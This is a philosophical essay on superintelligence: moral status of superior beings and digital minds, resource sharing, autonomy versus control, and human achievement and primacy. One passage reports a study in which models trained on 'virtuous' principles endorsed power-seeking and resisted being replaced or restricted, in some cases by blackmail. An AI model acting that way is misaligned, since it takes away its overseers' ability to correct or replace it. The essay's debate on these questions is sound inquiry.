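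Agar thinks we should expect this failure of imagination. In his view, anyone who properly understood the reasoning that gives "post-persons" their higher status could do some of it, however badly, and would therefore be a post-person too. He suggests deferring to beings who reason much better than we do, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him that 0.999… equals 1. But mathematicians can prove this to him, for instance by multiplying 0.333… by three. A machine that claimed to outrank people for reasons they could never follow would be asking for far more trust, and it would be judging its own status. People can also understand many abilities they lack, as someone deaf from birth can know what hearing allows other people to do.

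McMahan is more cautious than Agar. He suspects Buchanan is right that more of the same capacities would not give anyone a higher status. But he thinks our self-consciousness and ability to act on reasons emerged when capacities already present in animals improved together, so further improvements might produce new capacities too. Supra-persons might, for example, have a kind of free will that prior causes do not determine. Many people believe humans already have this and that it sets them above animals. Or supra-persons might actually experience another individual's mental states while reflecting on those states from their own point of view, which could make them better moral agents than empathy makes us.

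Both abilities matter morally, but it is unclear whether either would raise a being's status. A dentist who could feel her patients' toothache would probably treat them more gently and deserve praise for that, but her own toothache would matter no more than anyone else's.

The lower edge of Buchanan's threshold is also open to question. In *Genetic Enhancement, Post-persons, and Moral Status*, a reply to his critics, the philosopher David DeGrazia doubts that there is a meaningful break in accountability between the most immature persons and the most cognitively complex non-persons. A toddler who hits her brother is only slightly accountable, and so perhaps is a dog that chews a shoe. If accountability increases gradually, Buchanan's threshold is one point on a continuum, and someone else could choose another, higher one.

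McMahan finds it "too congenial to be true" that people should share the top level with every superior being while all animals remain below. The people who draw this line place themselves just above it, which is a good reason for them to recheck their argument, but their conclusion could still be correct.

### Rescue and sacrifice

Suppose a flood is about to destroy a building, and a rescuer has time to save either Ben or a conscious superintelligence that has no backup copy. If the machine has a higher status, she should save it, just as the firefighter should save the woman rather than the cat. On Buchanan's view the two have equal status, so she might toss a coin unless something else breaks the tie. The machine might have more to lose, for example if it would live another ten thousand years and Ben another forty. She might also be entitled to favour a fellow human, as a mother may save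 her own child before a stranger's.

Killing Ben to save the machine is harder to justify than leaving him behind. People often describe persons as inviolable, and it is not obvious how anything could be more inviolable than that. McMahan replies that hardly anyone thinks persons are absolutely inviolable. Most people would allow killing one innocent person if that were the only way to prevent enough other murders, for example, about a thousand. If supra-persons had a higher status, the number required might depend on whether those killed and those saved were persons or supra-persons.

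| Who is killed | Who is saved | How many must be saved |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person | Ordinary people | About 1,000 |
| One ordinary person | Supra-persons | Perhaps 900 or 950 |
| One supra-person | Ordinary people | Perhaps 1,100 or even 2,000 |

But McMahan also supposes that supra-persons would live longer and have a greater capacity for well-being. They would then lose more by dying, which alone could explain his numbers even if everyone had the same status. To test status by itself, we would have to imagine supra-persons who lived no longer than Ben and enjoyed life no more than he does. It is then much less clear why killing him to save 950 of them should be permissible if killing him to save 950 humans is not.

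Agar fears that superior beings would be entitled to sacrifice people routinely, not only in emergencies, as humans already sacrifice animals. Humans eat sheep, and they give monkeys diseases to test medicines. Agar calls a chance to gain a great benefit in this way a "supreme opportunity". He considers two explanations for why such opportunities do not justify killing persons to benefit other persons, even to obtain an excellent vaccine. Persons may be protected because they can reason, in which case they would keep that protection after superior beings arrived. Or they may be protected because no one involved has a higher status, in which case superior beings could sacrifice them. Agar prefers the second explanation because other gaps in status seem to permit sacrifice. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we experiment on rhesus monkeys to help human patients.

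However, these examples fit the first explanation equally well. Carrots and monkeys lack the kind of practical reason that Buchanan thinks makes someone a person, so we would expect them to lack the protection even if it did not depend on having the highest status. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need an example of a being that has this kind of reason but a lower moral status than some other being, and we know of none.

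Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds another flaw in Agar's argument. Agar assumes that post-persons would treat people only in ways morality permits, yet he predicts how people would fare from how humans treat monkeys, often immorally. A fairer comparison would be with a world in which humans had never mistreated animals, where animals might be no worse off for having humans around.

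Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if it left other people worse off, because the post-persons might have extremely good lives. He imagines a godlike observer who can add persons to a world that contains only other animals. The animals would suffer as a result, but it is not clear that adding persons would be wrong. This is a reasonable point about what would make the world better. But the observer has nothing to lose, whereas people deciding whether to build a superior machine are in the position of the animals, and they may be entitled to protect themselves.

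A benevolent machine might refuse to let anyone die for its benefit. But if Agar is right, Ben would owe his life to the machine's generosity, much as the kind master's slave owes his comforts to his master.

### Stronger interests and greater numbers

If one being has a higher moral status than another, the same harm matters more when it happens to the first. But a being's claims can also outweigh another's because it has more to gain or lose, or because there are a great many others like it. Neither reason requires a higher status, and either could lead to people losing nearly everything they have.

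In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick described a "utility monster", a being that gains enormously more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce the greatest total well-being. Suppose a unit of electricity adds 1 unit of well-being if a human uses it and 1,000 if a digital mind does. A government with 100 units of electricity could create 100 units of well-being by giving it all to humans, 50,050 by dividing it equally, and 100,000 by giving it all to the digital mind. A utilitarian government would therefore give humans none of the electricity, even though it counts each unit of well-being equally, no matter who enjoys it.

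Nozick thought this result showed that utilitarianism was wrong. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, replies that our intuitions may be reversed if the monster begins in a state of massive suffering. If the electricity your television uses in an hour would end a digital mind's agony, you should probably switch the television off. But relieving agony may be more urgent than increasing happiness, so you can accept this and still deny that people should freeze to make a contented mind ecstatic.

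Shulman and Bostrom (2020) treat this possibility as a serious practical matter in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, which discusses digital minds with superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, such minds would probably be "super-beneficiaries", much better than humans at turning resources into well-being. They would also come to outnumber humans, because developers could create them much faster than people have children. Another post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that this conflates a single super-beneficiary, which can outweigh a single person, with a large population, which outweighs people only collectively.

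The distinction matters because the usual defence against a utility monster, rejecting utilitarianism and giving everyone a right to an equal share, does not protect humans if they are vastly outnumbered. Under equal shares, one human and one digital mind would each get half the electricity, however much more the digital mind enjoyed it. But if 8 billion humans were joined by 8 trillion digital minds, each with the same moral status as a human and equally strong interests, equal shares would leave humanity with about 0.1 per cent of the world's resources. With one vote each, humanity would also have about 0.1 per cent of the votes.

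Economic growth could make up for the smaller share of resources. According to the forum summary, digital minds would make the economy grow massively, and if it became ten thousand times larger, 0.1 per cent of it would be ten times what people have now. Growth would not help with votes, because a minority of 0.1 per cent can lose every election however rich it is. A constitution could give humans a veto on certain subjects, as some constitutions do for national minorities. It might also have to limit copying, since otherwise a candidate could win by duplicating his supporters. A government that told people how many children to have would interfere very seriously in their lives, and it is unclear whether limiting a digital mind's copies would be equally bad.

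### What a machine would need

None of this applies to a machine that has no interests of its own. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence concerns only how well a machine performs, so a superintelligence might surpass everyone and still have no moral status. A machine can matter for its own sake only if things can go well or badly for it. Many philosophers think this requires consciousness, and perhaps the ability to feel pleasure and pain. Others think that having desires might be enough. Buchanan's theory leaves open whether a machine would be a person if it could give and respond to reasons extremely well without feeling anything.

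Some philosophers think the question is no longer only about the future. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that several leading theories of mind and well-being together imply that some existing AI systems have well-being. They do not claim to have proved that any AI system does. Their argument is only as strong as those theories, which philosophers and psychologists developed for humans and other animals.

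Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, is more sceptical. He distinguishes sentience from simulation, and notes that users of ELIZA often believed it understood them even after being told how it worked. A language model's statements about its feelings are also poor evidence that it has any, since it has learned from a great deal of human writing about feelings. Chesterman mainly discusses legal personality, which he thinks states could give to AI systems but at present should not. One of his reasons is that a manufacturer could escape blame by arguing that its robot should pay for any damage, even if the robot owned nothing. Legal personality would not settle a machine's moral status in any case, just as the legal personality of a river in New Zealand does not show that the river can suffer.

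Multiplying the number of digital minds by the probability that they are conscious does not remove the uncertainty. If there is a 1 per cent chance that 8 trillion digital minds are conscious, the expected number of conscious minds among them is 80 billion, ten times the human population. But if the minds are all built the same way, probably all of them are conscious or none is. A government that gave them most of its resources because of that calculation would have a 99 per cent chance of impoverishing people for machines that felt nothing. If it ignored them, it would have a 1 per cent chance of neglecting a thousand times as many conscious beings as there are humans. It could reduce both risks by limiting the number of such machines until there was better evidence.

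### Autonomy for machines and control for people

If a machine did have moral status, it might have a claim to run its own life, which would conflict with the human control that Russell and others want. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) tested this conflict with language models. The researchers wrote three sets of principles. The "virtuous" set, drawn from modern versions of Aristotle's ethics, encouraged excellence, autonomy, a sense of self-worth, honesty and justice. The "subordinate" set drew on Aristotle's infamous account of the natural slave and required the model to take its goals from human beings. The third set described an ordinary helpful and harmless assistant. For each set, an AI model criticised and rewrote sample answers to fit the principles, and the researchers trained models on the results.

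The researchers then asked the models to accept or reject statements, such as that gaining as much power as possible was the best way to achieve their goals. In other tests, a user pressed a model to give up some of its authority, or the model read office emails about its organisation's plans to replace or restrict it. The virtuous models accepted more of the risky statements and resisted human decisions more strongly than the subordinate models did. But the subordinate models were more willing to help users with things like crime, bullying and making weapons, since a model that has learned to obey people will also tend to obey bad people.

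The paper's title overstates its results. Del Pinal and his colleagues count any disposition as an existential risk if it would give very capable machines more autonomy and more potential to control people. They conclude that our flourishing would then "not be entirely up to us", but they do not claim that virtuous machines would try to harm anyone. In the email test, a model was scored as resisting if it used blackmail, but also if it only asked the staff to reconsider, which a good employee might do. And since the virtuous principles encouraged autonomy, it is not very surprising that models trained on them expressed a desire for more of it.

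Virtue and obedience may also be easier to combine than the experiment suggests. Aristotle thought a good citizen should know how to be ruled as well as how to rule. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which Del Pinal and colleagues discuss, Anthropic aims to make Claude a "good, wise, and virtuous agent" but also asks it not to undermine human oversight. A virtuous machine could accept such a limit for now if it understood that people could not yet verify its values.

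That would make control safer for people without making it fair to the machine. If Sparrow is right that a friendly superintelligence would be our master, by the same reasoning people who could switch off or retrain a conscious machine at will would be its masters, however kindly they treated it. Training the machine to enjoy obeying would remove any resentment, but the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue that it would be wrong to give a machine that deserved human-like consideration a servile character, even a cheerful one. Human beings don't choose their original desires either, but parents who raised a child to want nothing except to serve them would still wrong her, even if she grew up happy.

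Quarantine may be a better model for legitimate control than slavery. Doctors can confine a traveller who has done nothing wrong and has the same moral status as they do, because he might be infectious. They have to make him as comfortable as they can and release him when a test shows that he is safe. People could justify controlling a conscious machine in the same way, without claiming that it ranked below them. But nobody has a test for whether a superintelligence is safe to release, so its quarantine might never end.

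Agar advises against creating post-persons, since nobody has a duty to bring such needy beings into existence. If developers likewise avoided creating conscious machines, they would not have to choose between confining such a machine and trusting it with its freedom. But they would need to know which machines could be conscious, and at present they can only guess.

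## Self-respect, achievement and purpose when machines do better

People could keep their freedom, dignity and moral status and still feel that superior machines had made their own efforts less worthwhile. An amateur pianist might practise a Schubert sonata that her phone can play perfectly, a doctor's patients might get better diagnoses from a machine, and a mathematician might finish a proof and learn that a machine had proved the theorem a few days earlier. Nobody has coerced or insulted any of them, but each might wonder what the point of their effort was.

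People may lose self-respect, achievement or purpose when machines do better than they do. Rawls defined self-respect as a person's secure conviction that her plan of life is worth carrying out, along with confidence that she can carry it out. An achievement is, roughly, something difficult that a person brings about by her own competence. A person has a purpose if she has an aim that gives her good reason to act. None of these definitions requires her to be the best at anything or to be needed. But people do care about being good at things and being needed, so the definitions may leave something out.

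### Self-respect and comparison

Nozick argued that people's self-esteem depends on comparison. In his example, a man in an isolated mountain village can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150, while nobody else there can sink more than one. He thinks he is very good at it until Jerry West, an American professional basketball star, turns up. According to Nozick, there is no standard of doing something well apart from how well others do it or could do it. If Nozick is right, people living with a superintelligence would permanently face a far better performer in everything they do.

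The man should think less of his shooting. But he has no reason to think his life is not worth living, unless he had built it around being the best shot. Rawls thought that people mostly compare themselves with others in a similar position, and that belonging to some group whose members value what one does is normally enough for self-respect. The pianist has been able to hear recordings of the world's best pianists all her life, but she compares herself with the others in her piano club and with how she played last year. Most people are like her, since hardly anyone is the best at anything. A superior machine would directly threaten the self-respect of only the few people whose plans require them to be the best.

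In 1956, the German philosopher Günther Anders described a feeling he called Promethean shame, after the Titan who stole fire for mankind. Grigenti, in *Günther Anders*, describes it as the shame people feel at the embarrassingly high quality of the things they have made. At a technology exhibition in California, Anders had noticed a friend hiding his hands behind his back, as if they were too clumsy to be seen beside such precise machines. *Prometheanism*, a book that includes an English translation of Anders's essay, connects the shame with feelings of obsolescence and solitude.

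Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) explains why Anders thought people were not proud of making such good machines. Most people have no part in designing or building the products around them. They encounter them in shops, as things they can or cannot afford, so a product is more likely to prove "one's own insufficiency" than their power. Ultimately, they are ashamed of having been born instead of made. A superintelligence would make this worse, because if machines designed the next machines, even the engineers would have little to be proud of.

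The friend's shame makes sense only if hands ought to be as precise as drills. Political Theology's *Technological Totalitarianism* describes a similar assumption when it says that the modern person comes to measure her worth by the flawless workings of machines. She could use a different measure, because people also value hands for things a drill is no good for, such as stroking a cat. Anders might answer that she does not choose the measure alone. If a warehouse times its staff against robots, a packer who privately rejects the comparison may still lose his job because of it. That is a good reason to object to how the warehouse treats him, but it gives him no reason to be ashamed, just as a person has no reason to be ashamed of his accent because snobs laugh at it.

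People may also protect their self-image by changing their idea of what makes them human. The psychologists Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect, and they studied it in five studies with 5,111 participants in all. In one experiment, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each of 20 traits was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to traits on which people seem far ahead of machines, such as personality, morality and relationships.

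People's answers to a questionnaire just after reading an article reveal little about how they will feel after living with superior machines for thirty years. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will get used to AI and stop redefining themselves. The readers may also not have been defensive, because relationships may matter more to being human than logic does. But if people value relationships only because machines are bad at them, that reason will run into the same problem as Safranski's appeal to spirit.

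Research on art provides some evidence of defensiveness. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who liked the same artwork less when it was labeled as AI-made. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Part of this preference may be reasonable, since people also value an original painting more than a perfect copy. But the participants also judged the artwork less creative when it had the AI label, and believing that humans are unique should not make a picture look worse.

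*AI-induced dehumanization* suggests a different danger. When machines seem to have social and emotional abilities, people credit them with a humanlike mind, though a lesser one than a person's. They then come to see other people, such as employees, as less human too, and treat them worse. This effect was weaker when the machines had abilities that no human has, because people contrasted them with humans instead of grouping the two together. So a chatbot that passably imitates a receptionist might lower people's regard for receptionists more than an obviously superhuman machine would.

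### Whether achievement needs a rival's absence

The philosopher Gwen Bradford has given the most detailed recent account of achievement. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult process, carried out competently, that culminates in a product. The product need not be valuable. The first ascent of Everest was a great achievement, even though being on top of a mountain has no value in itself. Difficulty depends on the person, so tying one's shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm but not for most people.

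The competence condition excludes results due to luck. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) gives the example of a lottery winner, who went to the shop and brought about something extremely unlikely, but without using any skill. Bradford does not require the process to succeed reliably. The development of penicillin involved a lot of luck, and the winner of a very close race might easily have lost, but both results still depended on competence enough to meet the condition.

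Bradford appeals to perfectionism to explain why difficulty, which people usually avoid, can make something valuable. Perfectionism is the theory that a good human life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. She counts the will among these capacities, and people use it most when something is hard. Doing it competently also exercises their reason.

On this account, an achievement doesn't require being the best or producing something anyone needs. Bradford says that reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter would hardly be an achievement. But a helicopter parked at the foot of the mountain doesn't diminish the achievement of people who walk up. Likewise, a machine that plays better doesn't diminish the pianist's achievement. Bradford points out that people already bake their own bread when better bread is on sale, and what they do in their free time is good evidence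 of what they value for its own sake.

Her discussion of laundry is less reassuring. Washing all your clothes with a washboard would be difficult and therefore an achievement, but she thinks you should not bother, partly because you could achieve something more valuable. Finding a cure for cancer is better than winning a chess game because the cure is also valuable. If machines supplied every cure, people could still achieve things, but many of those achievements might be more like washing clothes with a washboard than like curing cancer.

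The doctor has this problem. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 400 would diagnose themselves correctly from a leaflet, she would diagnose 900 correctly, and the machine would diagnose 980 correctly. Before the machine arrived, 500 more patients got the right diagnosis than would have with only the leaflet. If she now insists on doing the work herself, 80 more get the wrong diagnosis than if she let the machine do it. Her work is as difficult and skilful as before, but she ought to stop doing it. She could still solve old cases as puzzles, and Bradford could count the solutions as achievements, but she became a doctor to help people. At least the machine does not undo her past work, since the patients she cured are still cured.

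The position of a mathematician whom a machine beats by three days is more mixed. She keeps her achievement, by Bradford's definition, but loses the satisfaction of adding something to human knowledge. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan worked with few books and little help before he came to Cambridge, and his collaborator G. H. Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of his best work in India was rediscovery. Hardy did not admire him less for it, and the rediscovered results fit Bradford's definition as well as the original ones. But Hardy also thought it a great pity that so much of Ramanujan's talent had gone into proving what others already knew.

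A mathematician may keep some of her achievement even if a machine also proves her theorem. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston wrote that the measure of success in his field was whether the work helped people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. If the machine's proof is correct but nobody can follow it, her proof may be the one that matters to other mathematicians, though a superintelligence might also explain things better than she does.

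### The achievement gap at work

People can still climb mountains that helicopters can reach, but employees usually can't ignore the machines their employer buys. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that automation will open "achievement gaps" at work, even for people who keep their jobs. They judge a person's achievement by how valuable her product is, how far she produces it by more than luck, how much effort or training it takes, and how freely she does it. A warehouse worker who follows a route planned by an algorithm can end the day exhausted without having contributed much of her own. A mechanic who maintains the robots does necessary work but doesn't make the product herself, just as a road crew doesn't play the music at a concert.

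People who direct the machines may deserve less credit for the results than they seem to. AlphaGo's programmers built a player that beat one of the best in the world, but some of its moves surprised them, so they could hardly take credit for those moves. A company director who asks a superintelligence for a better engine might deserve no more credit for it than a king does for a cathedral he ordered.

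In *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Daniel Tigard agrees that there is good reason to worry about meaningful work, but he thinks the talk of achievement gaps rests on several conceptual ambiguities. The comparison with "responsibility gaps", cases in which a machine injures someone and nobody seems to be to blame, does seem weak. An injured person may want somebody to answer for the injury, but a cured patient lacks nothing if nobody deserves praise for the cure, except perhaps someone to thank. So the loss is one of opportunity, and it falls on the people who would have liked to earn the praise.

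How serious the loss of achievement is depends on the job. Plenty of work, such as stapling papers, offers little achievement now, and few people would miss it. Danaher and Nyholm also suggest some remedies, such as letting furniture workers carve their own designs on machine-made tables, or encouraging people to take pride in what a whole team produces. The carving would work only while customers were willing to pay for it, and pride in a team is harder to feel when the team could manage without you. Lastly, they suggest that people could find achievement outside work, where they would have more freedom to choose what to attempt, though machines might leave them less to achieve there as well.

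### Being needed

Someone who has achieved a lot can still want to be useful. In Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels about the Culture, superintelligent Minds run a society in which people live for about four hundred years in perfect health. The one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within itself is "the urge not to feel useless", so it tries to improve less advanced civilisations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Amputation of Destiny* that this is not enough.

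He compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat a witch. Aslan could have managed without them, so the children are only "along for the ride". Similarly, the Minds could do the Culture's good works better and faster than any human, and inventing small roles to make people feel useful would not give their lives meaning. Good works would also stop providing a purpose once there was nobody left to rescue.

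Yudkowsky objects to having the Minds live alongside people and take over the role of main character. His objection is not envy, because he accepts that the universe probably contains many minds far greater than his, and they do not trouble him. He asks whether his readers would not rather live without the Minds if they could have the same health, wealth and freedom either way. He has an imaginary critic reply that the Minds provide the health and wealth, and he answers that this makes them a necessary evil. They may be well worth accepting, however, if the alternative is that people go on dying of cancer.

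In the comments under the post, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky was only stating his own wishes. Yudkowsky replied that he could do little to argue for valuing something for its own sake beyond describing the pictures that make it attractive. That is fair, but other people may feel differently about the same pictures. One reader said that he would never be the main character anyway, so he did not care who was, as long as the story continued. Almost everyone who has ever lived could say the same. Few medieval peasants had any influence on the great events of their time, but many presumably thought their lives had a point.

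The peasants were needed, though, if only by their families and neighbours. People can be needed for what they do or for who they are. A patient needs a diagnosis, and it does not matter to him who provides it. A girl whose father is away wants him to come home, and a cleverer and more patient substitute would not satisfy her. Machines can end people's usefulness in the first way without affecting the second. This would protect a lot of what people value, although it is little comfort to the doctor, or to someone with no close friends or family who was depended on only at work.

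Yudkowsky offers two remedies: either superintelligences stay out of human pursuits, or human-level minds get a different emotional makeup, so that they don't feel overshadowed by greater minds. Giving living people that makeup would raise the earlier worry about machines that shape people's wishes. The first remedy could harm people too. If a superintelligence withheld a cure so that human researchers could have the satisfaction of finding it, patients would die in the meantime. Yudkowsky would not want this either, since he says that people who need rescue should get it as fast as possible. His first remedy therefore suits a world that has already dealt with its emergencies.

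### Games and the solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers a "post-instrumental" world, where no emergencies are left and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* contrasts this with older, "shallow" utopias, which still have scarcity and disease but handle them better. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) explains that people would lose more than their jobs, because AI could do almost anything better than we could, including our personal enrichment. Tiny machines might exercise your muscles while you slept, and a change to your brain might teach you Portuguese without lessons.

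A machine that could give people skills overnight would threaten even the pianist. She never minded that her phone played better than she did, because she wanted to play the sonata herself. But if a machine could give her that ability, she would no longer need to practise every day to gain it. She could still practise, as people still row across the Atlantic, but she would be choosing a difficulty she could remove at any time.

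The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that the ideal life would consist of playing games. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts rules that forbid her to carry it there, because without the rules there would be no golf. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines met every need, and argued that its inhabitants would do nothing but play games. He thought people work so that they can one day stop working and play. By his definition, a pianist who chooses to practise when a treatment could give her the same skill overnight has turned her practice into a game.

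Suits also saw what was wrong with this picture. At the end of the book, his hero has a vision of utopia's downfall. The inhabitants come to feel that their lives are hardly worth living if they are only games. So they persuade themselves that houses built by people are better than houses built by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they pass laws against the computers. The doctor might behave similarly if she wanted her old work back badly enough to deceive herself about its results.

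A solved world would also contain activities that are not games. If you promised your brother that you would read his novel, a machine could read it faster and understand it better, but it could not keep your promise. Nor could it attend your grandmother's funeral for you, or apologise to your wife. You have to do these things yourself, so there is no better means of doing them, and the obstacles are not artificial. A life made up of such things and difficult games might be good. But even in such a life, someone who wants her work to make the world much better than it would otherwise have been could not achieve that in Bostrom's solved world.

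### What happened in chess, Go and mathematics

People have kept playing chess even though machines have been better at it since the 1990s. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022, 25 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The figure counts everyone who has opened an account, and the pandemic and a popular television series about a chess prodigy brought many people to the site. Still, it would be strange for so many people to want to learn chess if superior machines had made it pointless. Go has lost players in Japan, but the decline began decades before any machine could beat a professional, so AlphaGo can't be the main reason.

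The best-known example of a player discouraged by machines is Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go player who had won 18 world titles when AlphaGo beat him by four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, saying that even if he became the number one, he would not be at the top. He had also been in a dispute with the professional players' association since 2016, so the machines may not have been his only reason. But his explanation makes sense for someone who had planned his life around being the best. The match also gave him what may be his most famous achievement, the move that turned the fourth game in his favour. Professionals still admire it, and it would be less famous if he had played it against a weaker opponent.

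*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The researchers used one such program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these new moves became associated with better play. Shin and colleagues say only that the programs may have prompted players to break with tradition, since a comparison of before and after cannot rule out other causes. Some of the improvement could also come from memorisation, because a player who memorises openings that programs rate highly will score well when a program judges him, whether or not he understands them.

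So being surpassed by machines need not make people worse at something or lead them to give it up. The study does not show whether the players enjoyed Go as much as before. For some of them, the game may have changed from exploring a mystery to learning a machine's answers.

Mathematicians have had less time to adjust. Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, points out that AI can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solve difficult open problems by itself. He thinks that valuing our own way of thinking does not make it more effective, just as a submarine outpaces any fish without paddling fins. How much mathematicians would mind being outdone depends on why they do mathematics. Hardy listed three motives for research: curiosity, professional pride, and the desire for reputation. A machine that answers every question could satisfy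 a mathematician's curiosity faster than she could, and leave her pride intact if she judges herself by the quality of her own work. Her reputation is more at risk, at least while credit goes to whoever proves a theorem first.

Chess may therefore be too optimistic a guide even to mathematics, and it is an even worse guide to work. Chess players can ban machines from competition, and organisers enforce the ban by searching players for hidden phones. Spectators want to see what a human being can do under pressure, mistakes included, but patients do not go to a doctor for that. A hospital that banned a better machine to protect its doctors' sense of achievement would harm its patients.

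Chess can also have separate human and computer championships without either spoiling the other. But a patient with a tumour has to choose one treatment, and a country can adopt only one budget. If it adopts a machine's budget, politicians who draft another for the satisfaction of writing it are playing a game in Suits's sense. If it adopts theirs, their work has a real purpose, but everyone has to live with their mistakes.

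## Whether it matters in itself that humans steer the future

When politicians let a better machine write the budget, they lose a purpose, but schools and hospitals may gain. Someone might still object that humans ought to make such decisions, whatever the results and however the politicians feel. Humans have primacy when they are the most capable agents and have the main say over the future. The objection treats human primacy as having final value, meaning value for its own sake. Other people value it only as a means to things like safety and freedom, and some think it has no value at all.

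### Equally good futures

We can imagine two histories of the next thousand years with the same number of people, who live equally long and happy lives, learn the same amount about the universe and leave behind equally beautiful cities and music. In the human-led history, human assemblies decide which diseases to cure first and which planets to settle, while in the machine-led history, kind machines decide. If the human-led history is better, human steering apparently has value in itself, because who steers is the only difference between the two.

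Many people would choose the human-led history, but perhaps only because they do not believe the description. Anyone who has worried about machines going wrong will suspect that the machine-led history could still end badly, and will therefore value human control as a safeguard. Some of the preference for human steering probably disappears if we imagine a historian comparing the two histories after both have ended, when nothing more can go wrong.

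The remaining preference may be for self-government or achievement, and people can have both without primacy. Danes govern themselves and take pride in what they have built, although several countries are much more powerful than Denmark. The same could be true in the milder outcome Bales describes, in which people keep the Earth while machines settle the rest of the galaxy. People may then have lost nothing they had reason to want for its own sake, since the decisions they no longer make mostly concern places where nobody they know will ever go. Their safety would depend on the machines' goodwill, but that again is a reason to value primacy as a means to safety.

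### Williams and the wiser aliens

The philosopher Bernard Williams would have thought it senseless to ask whether the universe is better with humans in charge. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006, he argues that nothing is important from the universe's point of view, because the universe has no point of view. This counts equally against people who think humanity is cosmically important and people who think it is insignificant.

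Human beings still matter more to us, and Williams thinks this needs no further justification. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking what they are like. Peter Singer, a philosopher known for defending animals, thinks special concern must be based on characteristics that make someone a person, such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why these characteristics should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, since we also value that. If they count because a world with them is simply better, the argument again assumes that the universe favors us.

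Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to instability, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. In a harsher version, they conclude that our prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will not improve until they remove us. Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species, which Williams says we already rely on whenever we give people special consideration because they are human. Collaborators who judged everything by principles they shared with the aliens might agree to humanity's removal. Williams thinks the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

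A well-disposed superintelligence would resemble the gentler aliens, and Williams explains how someone could resist it without thinking it wicked or stupid. But loyalty to humanity gives people a reason to protect one another and their way of life, which does not amount to a reason to want the main say over the future. A mother may rescue her own son first out of loyalty, but that loyalty gives her little reason to want him to be prime minister. Williams suggests that humans and aliens who could not live together might agree to leave each other alone, which would protect humanity's peculiarities without putting humans in charge of anyone else.

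### Whether loyalty to humanity is like racism

Singer and the ethicist Julian Savulescu replied that favouring one's own species is a prejudice like racism. Grau (2016) quotes their replies at length in *A Sensible Speciesism?* and defends Williams against them.

Williams thinks favouring humans works differently from racism and sexism. Racists and sexists seldom thought that race or sex was enough of a reason by itself, so when they had to justify themselves they made false claims about intelligence or character. People who favour humans feel no need for such claims. Savulescu answers that this difference is accidental, because a racist could favour his own race without giving any reason, and people who favour humans could give bad reasons, such as that humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that Williams admits favouring humans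 could still be a prejudice despite the difference. Savulescu still seems right on the point that matters, since a racist who admitted that he had no reason would be no less unjust.

Favouring humans over animals also differs from racism because animals cannot argue with us. The only question about them is how we should treat them, whereas a white man who asks only how "we" should treat black people is already prejudiced. This distinction is fair for animals, but it disappears if a machine with a mind asks why it should have less say than a human being. Williams makes the same point about the aliens, saying that anyone who thought their arrival raised only the question of how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. The comparison with racism is therefore stronger for such machines than for animals.

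Whether loyalty to humanity is respectable also depends on who has power. Williams notices that many people oppose group loyalty in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. As long as people can switch machines off and retrain them, "humans first" is the slogan of a ruling group. Under a superintelligence, it might be more like the slogan of a national minority that wants to keep its language. Loyalty to humanity may therefore be most respectable after humans have lost their primacy, when it is too late for that loyalty to justify keeping it.

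Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagines us discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon, and thinks we would hardly care. Grau answers that this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species is unimportant. Our everyday idea of a human being is much older than genetics, and we would still count our silicon neighbours as human. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu, and Grau credits Patrone with a similar point. Grau's answer is good, but it makes the boundary of humanity depend on how people respond to one another, and people may one day respond to some machines as they do to their neighbours.

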